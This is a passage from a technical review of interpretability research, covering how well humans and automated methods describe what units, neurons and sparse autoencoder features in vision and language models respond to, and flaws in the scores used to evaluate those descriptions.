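These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores of individual units. Each human score is based on about 30 answers, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that the resulting noise would limit any predictor to a correlation of about 0.82. They then used the machine scores to predict how people would do on units that nobody had tested. In InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, and asked 236 crowdworkers to do the task. People did better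 on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and worse on the low-scoring units.

The program measures only how much photographs resemble each other and does not model what a unit responds to, yet it predicts human scores almost as well as the noise in those scores allows. This suggests that people, too, may often solve the task by judging overall resemblance, which strengthens the earlier doubt about whether a correct choice shows any understanding of the unit.

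The program let the researchers score more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. They estimated that using people instead would have cost over a billion dollars. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 ranked as the most interpretable. Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. Most of the difference between models came from their worst units. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model, but some models also had a large group of units that scored only slightly above 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

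A unit can score high without doing anything sophisticated. Zimmermann and colleagues tracked a ResNet-50 through training and found that it scored above chance even before training began, apparently because many of its units depended on color. The average rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as the network got better at classifying images. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colors and basic shapes, then replaces them with more complicated ones that people find harder to understand.

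They also tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In a layer of InceptionV1 that already averaged 0.91, SAE features brought no clear benefit, but in a less interpretable layer of ResNet-50, they raised the average from 0.854 to as much as 0.922.

Nearly all of these scores concern extreme queries. The researchers also recomputed the ranking of models with queries from the 2nd and 98th percentiles, but they published it only as a chart and do not discuss how far the scores fell. Their comparison with human data offers a hint, because the program's scores and people's had a correlation of 0.98 across 14 experimental conditions. There were 14 because people had judged two of the nine networks in several settings, presumably the difficulty levels of the percentile test. If the harder levels were included, the program's scores must have fallen along with people's, which would mean that the drop came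 mainly from the less extreme photographs looking less like the references, not from human inattention.

### Right answers by elimination

The formula for the evidence also shows how someone could answer correctly without learning anything from the strongly activating references. Its terms can be regrouped:

evidence = [s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₋, E₊)] + [s(q₋, E₋) − s(q₊, E₋)]

The first bracket compares the two queries with the strongly activating references, and the second compares them with the weakly activating ones. If the program could learn nothing from the photographs in E₊, the first bracket would be zero. The second could still be positive, because the weakly activating query tends to resemble the weakly activating references. The program would then be choosing by elimination, a strategy that some of Borowski and colleagues' participants described.

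Colin and colleagues repeated the task for two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, but replaced the top images with photographs from the middle of each unit's distribution, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs reveal little or nothing about what activates the unit strongly, so people who relied on them should have scored 50% by chance. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, in 2,480 trials, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, in 1,840 trials. Both results are significantly above chance, with margins of error of about 2 points.

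The starting point therefore differs between networks, which makes raw scores hard to compare. With the usual references, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's score with mid-ranked references, and the order reverses. But subtraction is not the only reasonable correction. If people can answer a share b of the trials without the top images, and the top images give them the answer to a share k of the rest, then

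accuracy = b + k(1 − b), so k = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b)

With b = 0.5, this is the earlier correction for guessing. The table compares the two corrections.

| Network | Top references | Mid-ranked references | Difference | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26 points | 0.57 |

(Colin and colleagues give the second difference as 27 points, presumably because they started from unrounded scores.) The transformer is ahead by subtraction, but the two networks are level on k. The control shows that a raw lead of 3 points means little, but it doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable network. The 2023 study didn't rely on such small gaps either, since its researchers set the threshold for practical relevance at 10 points.

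#### Does elimination explain the lead of photographs?

Photographs could have an advantage over optimized images partly because they make it easier to answer by elimination. The weakly activating query is always a photograph. People who see natural references can compare it with other photographs that activate the unit weakly, while people who see optimized references have to compare it with synthetic images made to lower the activation. The first comparison is probably easier, which would raise scores in the natural condition without showing anyone what activates the unit. Colin and colleagues ran their control only with photographs, so nobody has measured how much elimination helps people who see optimized images.

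Elimination can't be the whole explanation. In one condition of their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues showed one strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones, so there was nothing to match the weak query with. Photographs still led by 9 points, about half their lead in the condition with nine references of each kind. Elimination may explain some of the other half, but so may the greater variety of nine photographs.

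Elimination also complicates the percentile test. As the weakly activating query became less extreme, it presumably looked less like the weakly activating references, which made elimination less useful. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from that rather than from a failure to recognize what activates the unit. For ResNet-50, elimination alone raised accuracy about 10 points above chance with the most extreme queries. The conclusion for optimized images does not depend on how people reached their answers, because accuracy was close to chance and so neither strategy can have helped much.

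### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues wanted tasks that people could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. In one, people see a new photograph and click where they think a feature is active. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

They used these tasks to compare six vision transformers. Two were trained to classify images using human-made labels, and four were foundation models, trained on very large collections of images for general use. For the units, they used SAE features from each model's last layer, because single neurons are often polysemantic. They took one random photograph from each of 559 broad classes and chose the three features that contributed most to the model's classification of it, excluding features active on more than 10% of image patches.

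Before answering, all participants saw an optimized image made with MACO, the nine photographs that activated the feature most, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature was active. Because they saw the optimized image and the photographs together, we cannot tell from the study which helped them more.

#### Scoring a click

The score for a click depends on p, the share of the new photograph's pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked spot. If pₘ is the same share for the heatmap's average value, then

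score = 0.5 × p / pₘ, if p is below pₘ

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − pₘ) / (1 − pₘ), otherwise

A click on a spot with average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the highest point scores 1. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5pₘ, where pₘ is the share of pixels below the average activation. This equals 0.5 only if pₘ is 0.5. For a feature concentrated in one small area, pₘ might be 0.8, and random clicks would then average 0.35. The scale therefore tends to score concentrated features somewhat lower, so it is unlikely to explain why models with such features did best.

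The clicking task comes closer to ordinary inputs than the two-choice task does, because its new photographs seem to be the 559 that the researchers had drawn at random, not ones picked for high activation. But each feature was tested only on photographs for which it was among the three most important features, and nobody had to recognize an image to which the feature does not respond.

#### Scoring a description

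To score the descriptions, the researchers cropped the most active area from each of the nine top photographs and used CLIP to measure how well the text matched the crops. They also measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The CLIP score tests a description only on photographs that its writer had just seen, so, like the recall scores that Oikarinen and colleagues criticized, it cannot measure whether the description also fits images that activate the feature less.

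#### Results for six models

The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the quality checks. All scores are medians except confidence, which is an average.

| Model | Training | Click score | Match with top images | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 0.80 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 0.86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
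| DINOv2 | Images only | 0.71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 0.80 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 0.80 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 0.71 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The match scores look low because CLIP rarely gives text and images a high similarity. Descriptions paired with the wrong features averaged 0.19.

ViT-B beat all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on every measure except confidence. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B remained first, although DINOv3 and CLIP moved ahead of ViT-S. Neither clicking nor describing scores correlated significantly with the models' performance on standard vision tasks. This agrees with the 2023 finding that more capable networks are not easier to interpret, so that finding no longer depends on a task that people can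 solve by elimination.

Click scores were highest for models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas, with a correlation of 0.91 across the six models. The correlation is strong, but six models is a very small sample, and other differences between them could be responsible. The relationship makes sense for a clicking task, since people have no obvious place to click when a feature is active across half a photograph.

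People who looked at DINOv2's top images were more confident that they understood its features than with any other model, but they also clicked on the wrong places most often and their descriptions agreed the least.

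## Units that respond to several different things

Many units respond to several different things, but a unit's top images may show only one of them. This may be why people sometimes misjudge a unit after studying those images.

When two things activate a unit, the result of gradient ascent depends on how the unit combines them. Let s be the amount of snow in an image and d the amount of dog, and let the penalty be 5(s² + d²). If the unit adds its two responses, so that a = 10s + 4d, the ascent always ends at s = 1 and d = 0.4, which is a snow scene with a faint dog in it. If only the stronger response counts, so that a = max(10s, 4d), there are two peaks, one with snow alone and one with a dog alone, and the starting point determines which one the ascent reaches. A list of top natural examples fails for a simpler reason. It shows whichever cause produces the largest activations.

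### One concept in several forms

Erhan and colleagues found that most of their random starts led to the same pattern. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune therefore chose the starting points deliberately. They studied a variant of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For a class output, their method works as follows:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training images of the class and record the 4,096 activations that each produces in the layer before the output.
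2. Compress each list to 50 numbers and then to two, with standard methods (PCA and t-SNE) that keep similar images close together.
3. Divide the resulting points into ten clusters with k-means.
4. Average the 15 images nearest to the center of each cluster, pixel by pixel, into one blurry image.
5. Start gradient ascent from each of these averages instead of from noise.

For "bell pepper", this produced separate images of a single red pepper, several yellow peppers, and green peppers on a cutting board. For "movie theater", some images showed rows of seats and others showed the front of the building by day or night. The images for "grocery store" included rows of produce, a cashier, and the storefront. The network classified some of the produce images more confidently as "custard apple" or "fig" than as "grocery store".

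The ascent starts from photographs, which raises the question of what it adds to the clusters. Nguyen and colleagues started it from mixtures of two photographs from different clusters, and it usually ended in one form or the other rather than a hybrid. For ostriches, the result was either large heads against the sky or whole birds on a plain. When it started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper, however, it produced a whole pepper. The network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers, which the photographs alone could not have shown. But the ascent may also reach whole peppers more easily because they are more common.

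For hidden units, the researchers clustered the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated each unit most. Units in the first two layers showed no distinct forms, and the variety increased from the third layer on. In the two hidden layers nearest the output, the method often failed. One unit's strongly activating images included turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, faces and trucks, but the ascent kept producing something like a turtle with goggles, even when it started from an average of faces or cars. The unit may respond to underwater things, or to a round outline that resembles goggles. Two techniques for locating the responsible pixels did not show which.

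For the "ostrich" output, the ascent also moved away from some of its starting points. One starting point was the average of a cluster of mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes, and the ascent turned it into ostriches. Starting near a kind of input that activates a unit less strongly therefore does not guarantee an image of that input.

### Rewarding variety

*Feature Visualization* describes a way to get varied images without any photographs. Olah and colleagues optimize several images at once and add a diversity term, which rewards them for differing from each other. For each image, they calculate a table G that records which channels in a layer are active in the same places:

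Gᵢⱼ = Σ (activation of channel i) × (activation of channel j)

The sum runs over all positions in the image. They then maximize

Σ a(xₚ) − λ Σ cos(Gₚ, G_q)

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different images p and q, cos measures how similar their tables are, and λ sets how much variety counts.

For one unit, the ordinary optimized image contained eyes and downward curves, and seemed to show the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The dataset examples broadly fit this interpretation, and included a spoon whose color and texture resembled fur. For another unit, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars.

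The diversity term can also make the ascent add spurious details. Suppose we optimize two images for a unit that gives 10 for snow and 4 for dogs. Two snow scenes have a similarity of 0.9, while a snow scene and a dog have 0.3. Rather than switch to a dog, the ascent could add stray eyes to the second snow scene, which would lower the similarity to 0.4 but the activation only to 9.5.

| Pair of images | Total activation | Objective |
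|---|---|---|
| Two snow scenes | 20 | 20 − 1.8λ |
| Snow, and snow with eyes | 19.5 | 19.5 − 0.8λ |
| Snow and a dog | 14 | 14 − 0.6λ |

The eyes score highest for any λ between 0.5 and 27.5, although the unit does not respond to them. Adding an irrelevant detail to make an input different often reduces activation less than switching to something that does activate the unit, but more weakly.

The term can also miss distinctions that a person would make. One unit responded to many kinds of ball, but the varied images did not clearly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls. Olah and colleagues think that clustering real images can divide such units more naturally.

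Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) argue in *Diverse feature visualizations* that, for units in hidden layers, the whole set of images that strongly activate a unit is more informative than the single image that activates it most. That set still leaves out images that activate the unit only moderately.

### Why unrelated concepts share a unit

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition. Chiaburu and colleagues describe it as a network representing more features than it has neurons, by giving them directions that are not at right angles to each other. For example, a layer with two neurons could store snow as (1, 0), dogs as (0.4, 0.9) and boats as (−0.7, 0.7). The first neuron then computes 1 for snow, 0.4 for dogs and −0.7 for boats, and the −0.7 becomes 0 if the network removes negative values. Its top images all show snow, but later layers can combine its weaker response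 to dogs with the second neuron's response to detect a dog. Superposition works best if few of the stored features occur in the same image, because the directions of features that occur together add up and become hard to tell apart.

### A weighted sum of concepts

If a neuron responds to several concepts at different strengths, a single label cannot describe it. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, use a weighted sum instead:

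predicted activation = w₁ P(c₁|x) + w₂ P(c₂|x) + …

P(c|x) is the probability that image x contains concept c, which they take from a dataset's labels or estimate with SigLIP. The sum 10 × snow + 4 × dogs would describe the invented unit exactly. They find the weights by fitting the sum to a neuron's activations, including weak ones, on 70% of the images. They add one concept at a time and stop at ten, or earlier if another concept barely improves the prediction.

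Neuron 136, in the last block of ResNet-50, is a real example similar to the invented unit. Its weighted sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. When the researchers divided its activation range into eight equal intervals, snow and skiing dominated the upper intervals and dog-like animals dominated the lower ones. Methods that used only the top images missed the dogs. The two meanings may be more closely related than they look, since ImageNet has a class for dogsleds. Neuron 140 also responded to different things across its range, but these were different kinds of bird, so a label such as "birds" would fit it throughout.

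Oikarinen and Weng also measured how much a neuron's strongest responses matter. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. The last column of the table is the share of the total effect divided by the share of the images.

| Images that activate the channel most | Share of its total effect | Effect per image, relative to the average image |
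|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% | 8.6 |
| Top 100 | 1.5% | 7.6 |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 5.1 |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 3.1 |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 1.5 |

A top image has a much larger effect than an average one, which is a reason to study top images. But they are so rare that more than 98% of the total effect comes from other images. The measure counts harmful and accidental changes as well as useful ones, so it does not show that all of this effect helps the network.

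On images not used in the fitting, the weighted sums based on SigLIP predicted the activations of ResNet-50's neurons with an average correlation of 0.38, versus 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. A second SigLIP model identified the concepts in the images, which might favor descriptions made with SigLIP, but the weighted sums still did better when a model from another family was used instead. Their advantage was much smaller in the later crowdsourced study.

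Replacing each neuron's activations with the predicted ones disturbed the network only about 7% less than replacing them all with the neuron's average, so even a description with several concepts captures little of what the network uses.

### Splitting a unit

Another approach is to divide a unit into parts that are easier to describe. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assume that a network computes each meaning of a neuron through a different set of earlier neurons. They take the 100 images that activate the neuron most and estimate how much each neuron i in the previous layer contributed to its activation A on each image:

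contribution = Aᵢ × ∂A/∂Aᵢ

The k-means algorithm then groups images with similar contributions. Each group becomes a "virtual neuron", and a new image belongs to the group whose center is nearest.

This method separated images of lipstick from images of boars for one neuron in ResNet-50, and printed letters from orcas for another. To test the method more widely, the researchers cropped each image to the part relevant to the neuron and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. Groups based on contributions were more distinct than groups based on activations in the neuron's own layer. This held for three ResNets and for two to five groups per neuron.

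However, CLIP's groups do not always correspond to different meanings. One neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, which appear in both dogs' ears and toy windmills. CLIP put the dogs and windmills in separate groups, although they may activate the neuron for the same reason. Dreyer and colleagues did not test the groups on people.

Splitting clearly helped only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in that layer of ResNet-50, and the researchers conclude that most of the neurons are rather monosemantic. La Rosa and colleagues, who examined the whole activation range in another network, judged that most neurons responded to unrelated concepts. The two studies used different criteria, but their results probably also differ partly because only La Rosa and colleagues looked below the top 100 images.

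### Five descriptions for one unit

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a similar method for language models. It leaves the unit whole and gives it five descriptions. The researchers take 1,000 passages spread evenly over the top 1% of a unit's activations and divide them into five clusters by meaning. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model, then describes the 20 strongest passages in each cluster. Earlier work had labeled one neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", but PRISM's descriptions of it covered quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

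To test a description, Gemini writes ten texts that fit it, and the researchers compare the activations for these with those for 1,000 unrelated texts. The score is the probability that a fitting text activates the unit more than an unrelated one, so guessing gives about 0.5. They scored 60 neurons of GPT-2 XL:

| Source of the descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of activations | 0.85 | 0.65 |
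| Top quarter | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Second quarter | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Third quarter | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Bottom quarter | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Random passages in random clusters | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Descriptions of other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

A rival method that writes one description per neuron scored 0.64. The best of PRISM's five descriptions scored much higher, but choosing the best of five raises the score by itself. Even descriptions of other neurons reached 0.65 when the best of five was chosen. PRISM's average description was about as good as the rival's single one. PRISM therefore finds at least one good description for most neurons, but its scores do not show that all five are right.

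The low scores for the lower quarters cannot show that weak activations have no describable meaning, because even accurate descriptions of those ranges would score low. A text that produces an activation between the 25th and 50th percentiles should activate the unit more strongly than only about 37% of ordinary texts do, so an accurate description of that range would score about 0.37. Testing such descriptions requires checking whether the texts' activations fall in the right range, not whether they exceed those of other texts.

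PRISM did worse on SAE features in two language models, where the best of five averaged 0.57 and 0.54. The formula adds nothing to the score when a fitting text and an unrelated text both leave a feature at zero, which may lower the scores of rarely active features.

### Do SAE features have one meaning?

If superposition causes polysemantic neurons, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features should be purer, because they correspond to directions rather than neurons. In vision, much of the evidence for this comes from top images, the images that activate a unit most. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses them to show that the network's own units mix several concepts, while SAE features capture blond hair, land or water backgrounds, and pictures of text. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that top images may not explain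 features that are not confined to one part of an image.

Even on this kind of evidence, SAE features do not always have a large advantage over neurons. In *Line of Sight* (2025), expert raters studied examples that activated the units of a model that handles both images and text, and found SAE features only slightly more interpretable than neurons. *Prisma* (2025), which introduces a toolkit for studying vision models, reports that some of its SAEs still had polysemantic features.

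#### A score for single meanings

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced a measure that does use the whole activation range. An image encoder, usually DINOv2, gives the similarity sₙₘ of every pair of images. The MonoSemanticity score averages these similarities, with more weight on pairs that both activate the feature strongly:

score = Σ ãₙ ãₘ sₙₘ / Σ ãₙ ãₘ

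where ã is the activation on a scale from 0 to 1. (The paper's own formula divides by the number of pairs, but a rarely active feature could then never come near the scores of up to 1.00 that the paper reports.)

The researchers checked the score against the judgment of 71 people, who saw two sets of highly activating images and chose the one that seemed more focused on a single concept. Their choices matched the score 79% of the time, ranging from 56% when the two sets had almost equal scores to 94% when the scores were very different. This shows that the score reflects how similar the top images look, but the participants saw no images with moderate activations.

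A unit can also score high and still have a second meaning. Suppose two images of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8, and a snow image and a dog image have a similarity of 0.05. The invented unit then scores 0.73, close to the 0.80 of a pure dog detector, because pairs of dog images account for about 91% of the weight. Yet its top images all show snow, so someone who relied on both the score and the top images would conclude that snow is the unit's only meaning.

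The paper's main comparison reports only the highest score in each layer, which was 0.01 for CLIP's own neurons and between 0.57 and 1.00 for SAE features. The highest score is a poor guide to typical features, and it may not depend on successful training. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the score to features derived from satellite data. SAEs with a frozen decoder (the part that turns features back into activations) reached much of the score of fully trained ones, and the highest score did not reliably distinguish the two.

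#### Dependence on the encoder

Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* that the score also depends on which encoder measures the similarity. The average similarity between two images is 0.52 with CLIP but only 0.07 with DINOv3, so the same features look purer when CLIP is used. This matters for current work such as *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which uses the score as its main measure of interpretability.

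Filus and Pokuciński propose an alternative that needs no encoder. They take all the images on which a feature's activation is above its training average and, for each pair, divide the number of SAE features active on both images by the number active on at least one. A low average across pairs means the images have little in common. One DINOv3 feature, whose top images mixed animals, textures, boats and food, scored 0.05 on this measure and about 0.3 on the older one. The new measure includes images with activations well below the highest, but it weights all images equally, so dogs would outweigh snow even more. It would also give a low score to a feature that responds to one color in very different scenes.

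#### Predicting new activations

When Chiaburu and colleagues tested descriptions of features on further images, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and dataset. Some individual features were much more predictable. In a survey of 16 people, participants' predictions correlated at 0.51 with the activations of a feature for branches and at 0.63 with those of a feature for water. A language model's predictions for the same features correlated at 0.66 and 0.88. The averages are low partly because the language model worked from short captions that omit much of what is in an image.

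SAEs probably separate some concepts that neurons mix, at least among the strongest activations. None of these studies tests whether the images that activate a feature moderately show the same thing as its top images. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues generated images of tennis balls at high activations and court-like surfaces at lower ones, which suggests that moderate and top images sometimes show different things.

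### How far down the examples reach

Clustering the top examples can reveal only the kinds of input that are among them. The invented unit's top 100 from 50,000 images are 50 snow scenes and 50 dogs, so clustering would reveal both. In a dataset 20 times as large with the same proportions, 1,000 snow scenes would rank above every dog, and the top 100 would all be snow. More data can make the description worse if the number of examples is fixed. Taking a fixed percentage, such as the top 2% that Nguyen and colleagues used for hidden units, would include dogs however large the dataset was. But if snow appeared in 3% of the images, snow scenes would fill the top 2% and the dogs would again be left out.

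Clustering the natural examples that activate a unit most can therefore reveal the different forms of a concept, provided that each form activates the unit strongly. It cannot find a cause whose examples never rank among the top activations. Optimized inputs have greater limitations. The best way to find several forms with them is to start the optimization from natural images, and it may still move away from a weaker cause toward a stronger one.

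Describing the unit's whole range of activations recovers the dogs, but a weighted sum of concepts may leave out the snow, because snow is so rare that including it barely improves the fit.

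## What language-model neurons and features do at weak activations

Neuron 136 of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and more weakly to dog-like animals. Units in language models can also respond to different things at different activation levels. Each unit has a separate activation for every token, so researchers can collect millions of activations for one unit and check what the text contains at each level.

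### Optimized prompts

Gradient ascent is hard to apply to text because words, unlike pixels, cannot change by small amounts. Early attempts on language models adjusted the list of numbers that represents a word and then took the nearest real word, but that word might barely activate the unit. Searching among real words guided only by activation usually ends in gibberish, because most combinations of words are gibberish.

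Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, searched among real tokens and rewarded fluency. They looked for the prompt t that maximizes

f(t) − λ H(t)

where f(t) is the unit's activation and H(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, which measures how surprising a language model finds each token, on average, given the tokens before it. The weight λ sets how much fluency counts. Since nobody knows the best λ for a unit in advance, they used eight values at once:

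1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, one for each λ.
2. For every position in each prompt, use the gradient to pick the 512 tokens that seem most likely to improve the objective.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token swapped for one of these candidates, and measure the activation and cross-entropy of every variant.
4. For each λ, keep the variant with the highest objective, then return to step 2.

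Thompson and colleagues ran the search for 300 rounds, restarting from a single surviving prompt every 30 rounds because the search often got stuck. This produced a series of prompts ranging from fluent text to nonsense that activates the neuron strongly. For one neuron in the language model Pythia-12B, the activation rose from about 0 to 6.7 along the series, while the cross-entropy rose from about 3.7 to 12. Passages of 12 tokens from The Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, and Thompson and colleagues treat text below 6 as reasonably ordinary.

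Across 60 runs, another neuron, in layer 10, responded strongly to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". It also responded to the misspelling "exmaple", which a dataset search would find only in a very large corpus, and to odd combinations such as "ie example, if". These combinations suggest that the neuron detects several phrases separately and adds up the evidence. At a typical level of fluency, optimized prompts activated it 1 to 1.5 units more than the most strongly activating passages from 500 million tokens of The Pile.

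But the neuron is mainly about examples only when its activation is above 5. Many other prompts produce activations up to 5, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not cover these. Someone who saw only the strongest prompts, which reached about 10, would not know about them. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so at least one run never reached the level where "example" is a good description.

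In a broader test, they optimized prompts for 50 random directions in each of seven layers and compared the results with a search through 100 million tokens of The Pile. Optimization reached higher values when there was no limit on how strange the prompts could be. When they kept only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the dataset search reached slightly higher values. So for these directions, the advantage of optimization came from prompts unlike ordinary text.

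Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, optimized an input one word long for each of 924 neurons in BERT. The input didn't have to be a real word and could be any weighted blend of the 30,522 items in BERT's vocabulary. The blends produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the single word that activated each neuron most.

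The blends were not close to any word. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, which is less than the similarity between "sofa" and "unit" (0.15). For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word was not the word that activated the neuron most. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that real words give an unfaithful picture of a neuron, because they use only about 3% of its potential activation. For ordinary behavior, the same figure is a reason to distrust the blends. BERT receives only real words in use, so a neuron's response to an impossible blend has no bearing on what it normally does. (Whole sentences may activate a neuron more than any single word, so the true share is probably above 3%.)

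### Predicting activations from a description

Language models can also describe units and test the descriptions. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of some passages, without seeing any of its activations. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations over all the tokens together.

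The score depends heavily on whether researchers use random passages alone or mix them with the passages that activate the neuron most. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the scores as generally low, but more encouraging on mixed passages. Even on those, GPT-4's predictions for a sample of 400 neurons had an average correlation of only 0.16 with the actual activations.

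The invented unit that gives 10 for snow and 4 for dogs shows why mixing top and random inputs raises the score. Over all 50,000 images, the description "snow" has a correlation of 0.33 with the activations. Suppose a researcher instead tests it on the top 50 images, which all show snow, and 50 random ones, which include two or three dogs and almost certainly no snow. The correlation rises to 0.99 because the dogs, the only images the description gets wrong, now account for about 2% of the total activation instead of 95%.

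Random inputs alone cause the opposite problem. A sample of fifty random images would contain no snow 95% of the time, so someone relying on the description "snow" would predict zero for every image. Correlation is undefined when all the predictions are equal. If researchers count such cases as zero, the average score is low even when the description fits the strongest responses perfectly. A low score on random text can mean that the description misses the weak activations, or that the sample is too small to contain the strong ones.

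OpenAI's announcement of the same name reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. According to the announcement, these descriptions account for most of the neurons' "top-activating behavior". The claim does not cover weaker activations.

The research group EleutherAI points out that such scoring favors recall, much as Oikarinen and colleagues found for vision models. Random passages rarely include the near misses that would expose an overly broad description, and the problem gets worse as features become rarer and more specific. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to GPT-4's descriptions, under which a neuron should activate on all text that fits its description and on no other text. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates. The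 study also found that the neurons had little or none of the effect on the model that their descriptions implied.

### Scoring a description without reading it

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (October 2026) found another problem with these scores. The data researchers use to test descriptions can reveal the answers, so a simple rule that ignores the description can score better than a language model that reads it.

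The clearest case is fuzzing, a test in which a language model is given a feature's description and a passage with some tokens marked, and has to judge whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing results from the website Neuronpedia, for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The passages that activated a feature were 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation was on the ninth token, the middle one. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating passages, so guessing gives 0.5.

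| Who or what answers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models that read the description | 0.838 |
| Rule: "yes" if the middle token is marked | 0.979 |
| Rule based only on the number of marks | 0.969 |

The second rule works because non-activating passages had more marks than activating ones, an average of 3.6 against 1.9. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks in non-activating passages were at random positions instead, the first rule would score about 0.88. The second rule uses the number of marks and does not depend on this reconstruction.

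The order of the passages in Bills and colleagues' published files is a different clue, because each neuron's five most activating passages come first. Predicting activity on every token of those five and none elsewhere gave an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 on the same neurons. GPT-4 did not see the passages in this order, so it could not have used the clue.

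The rule's success still matters for what the score means. Part of the variation in a neuron's activation is between passages, and the rest is between tokens within a passage. Let

η² = variation between passages / total variation

Predicting each passage's average activation for every token in it gives a correlation of exactly η. For the 400 neurons, η averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's score. Someone could therefore beat GPT-4 by telling top passages from random ones, without identifying which words matter or how activation changes from weak to strong.

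Chen's findings make the level of many earlier scores hard to interpret. A balanced accuracy of 0.84 is less impressive when counting marks gives 0.97. The findings do not show that the descriptions are worthless or that the language models relied on such shortcuts. In the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely made the same mistake, though Chen could not rule out that they used the number of marks.

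Chen also tested descriptions on text cut at random points, so that the position of the strongest activation revealed nothing. On 49 features, a commercial model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled among the features. Most of the 0.331 came from ranking tokens within passages. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions evidently contain real information, but Jev had scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's stored passages, and its score was lower on the new text for 44 of the 49 features. (The new passages were also longer and included more random text, which may explain part of the drop.)

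Comparisons between features seem more reliable than the scores themselves. The 49 features' rankings on the stored passages and on the new text had a correlation of 0.73, and Chen found no clear sign that the clue had reordered them. But with so few features and only one scorer, Chen could have missed a moderate reordering.

### Sparse autoencoder features at each level

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) designed their tests to avoid relying on top examples, because they had noticed that many neurons that seem to have one meaning in their top examples turn out to have several when weaker activations are included. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. To judge a feature, they divided its activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each.

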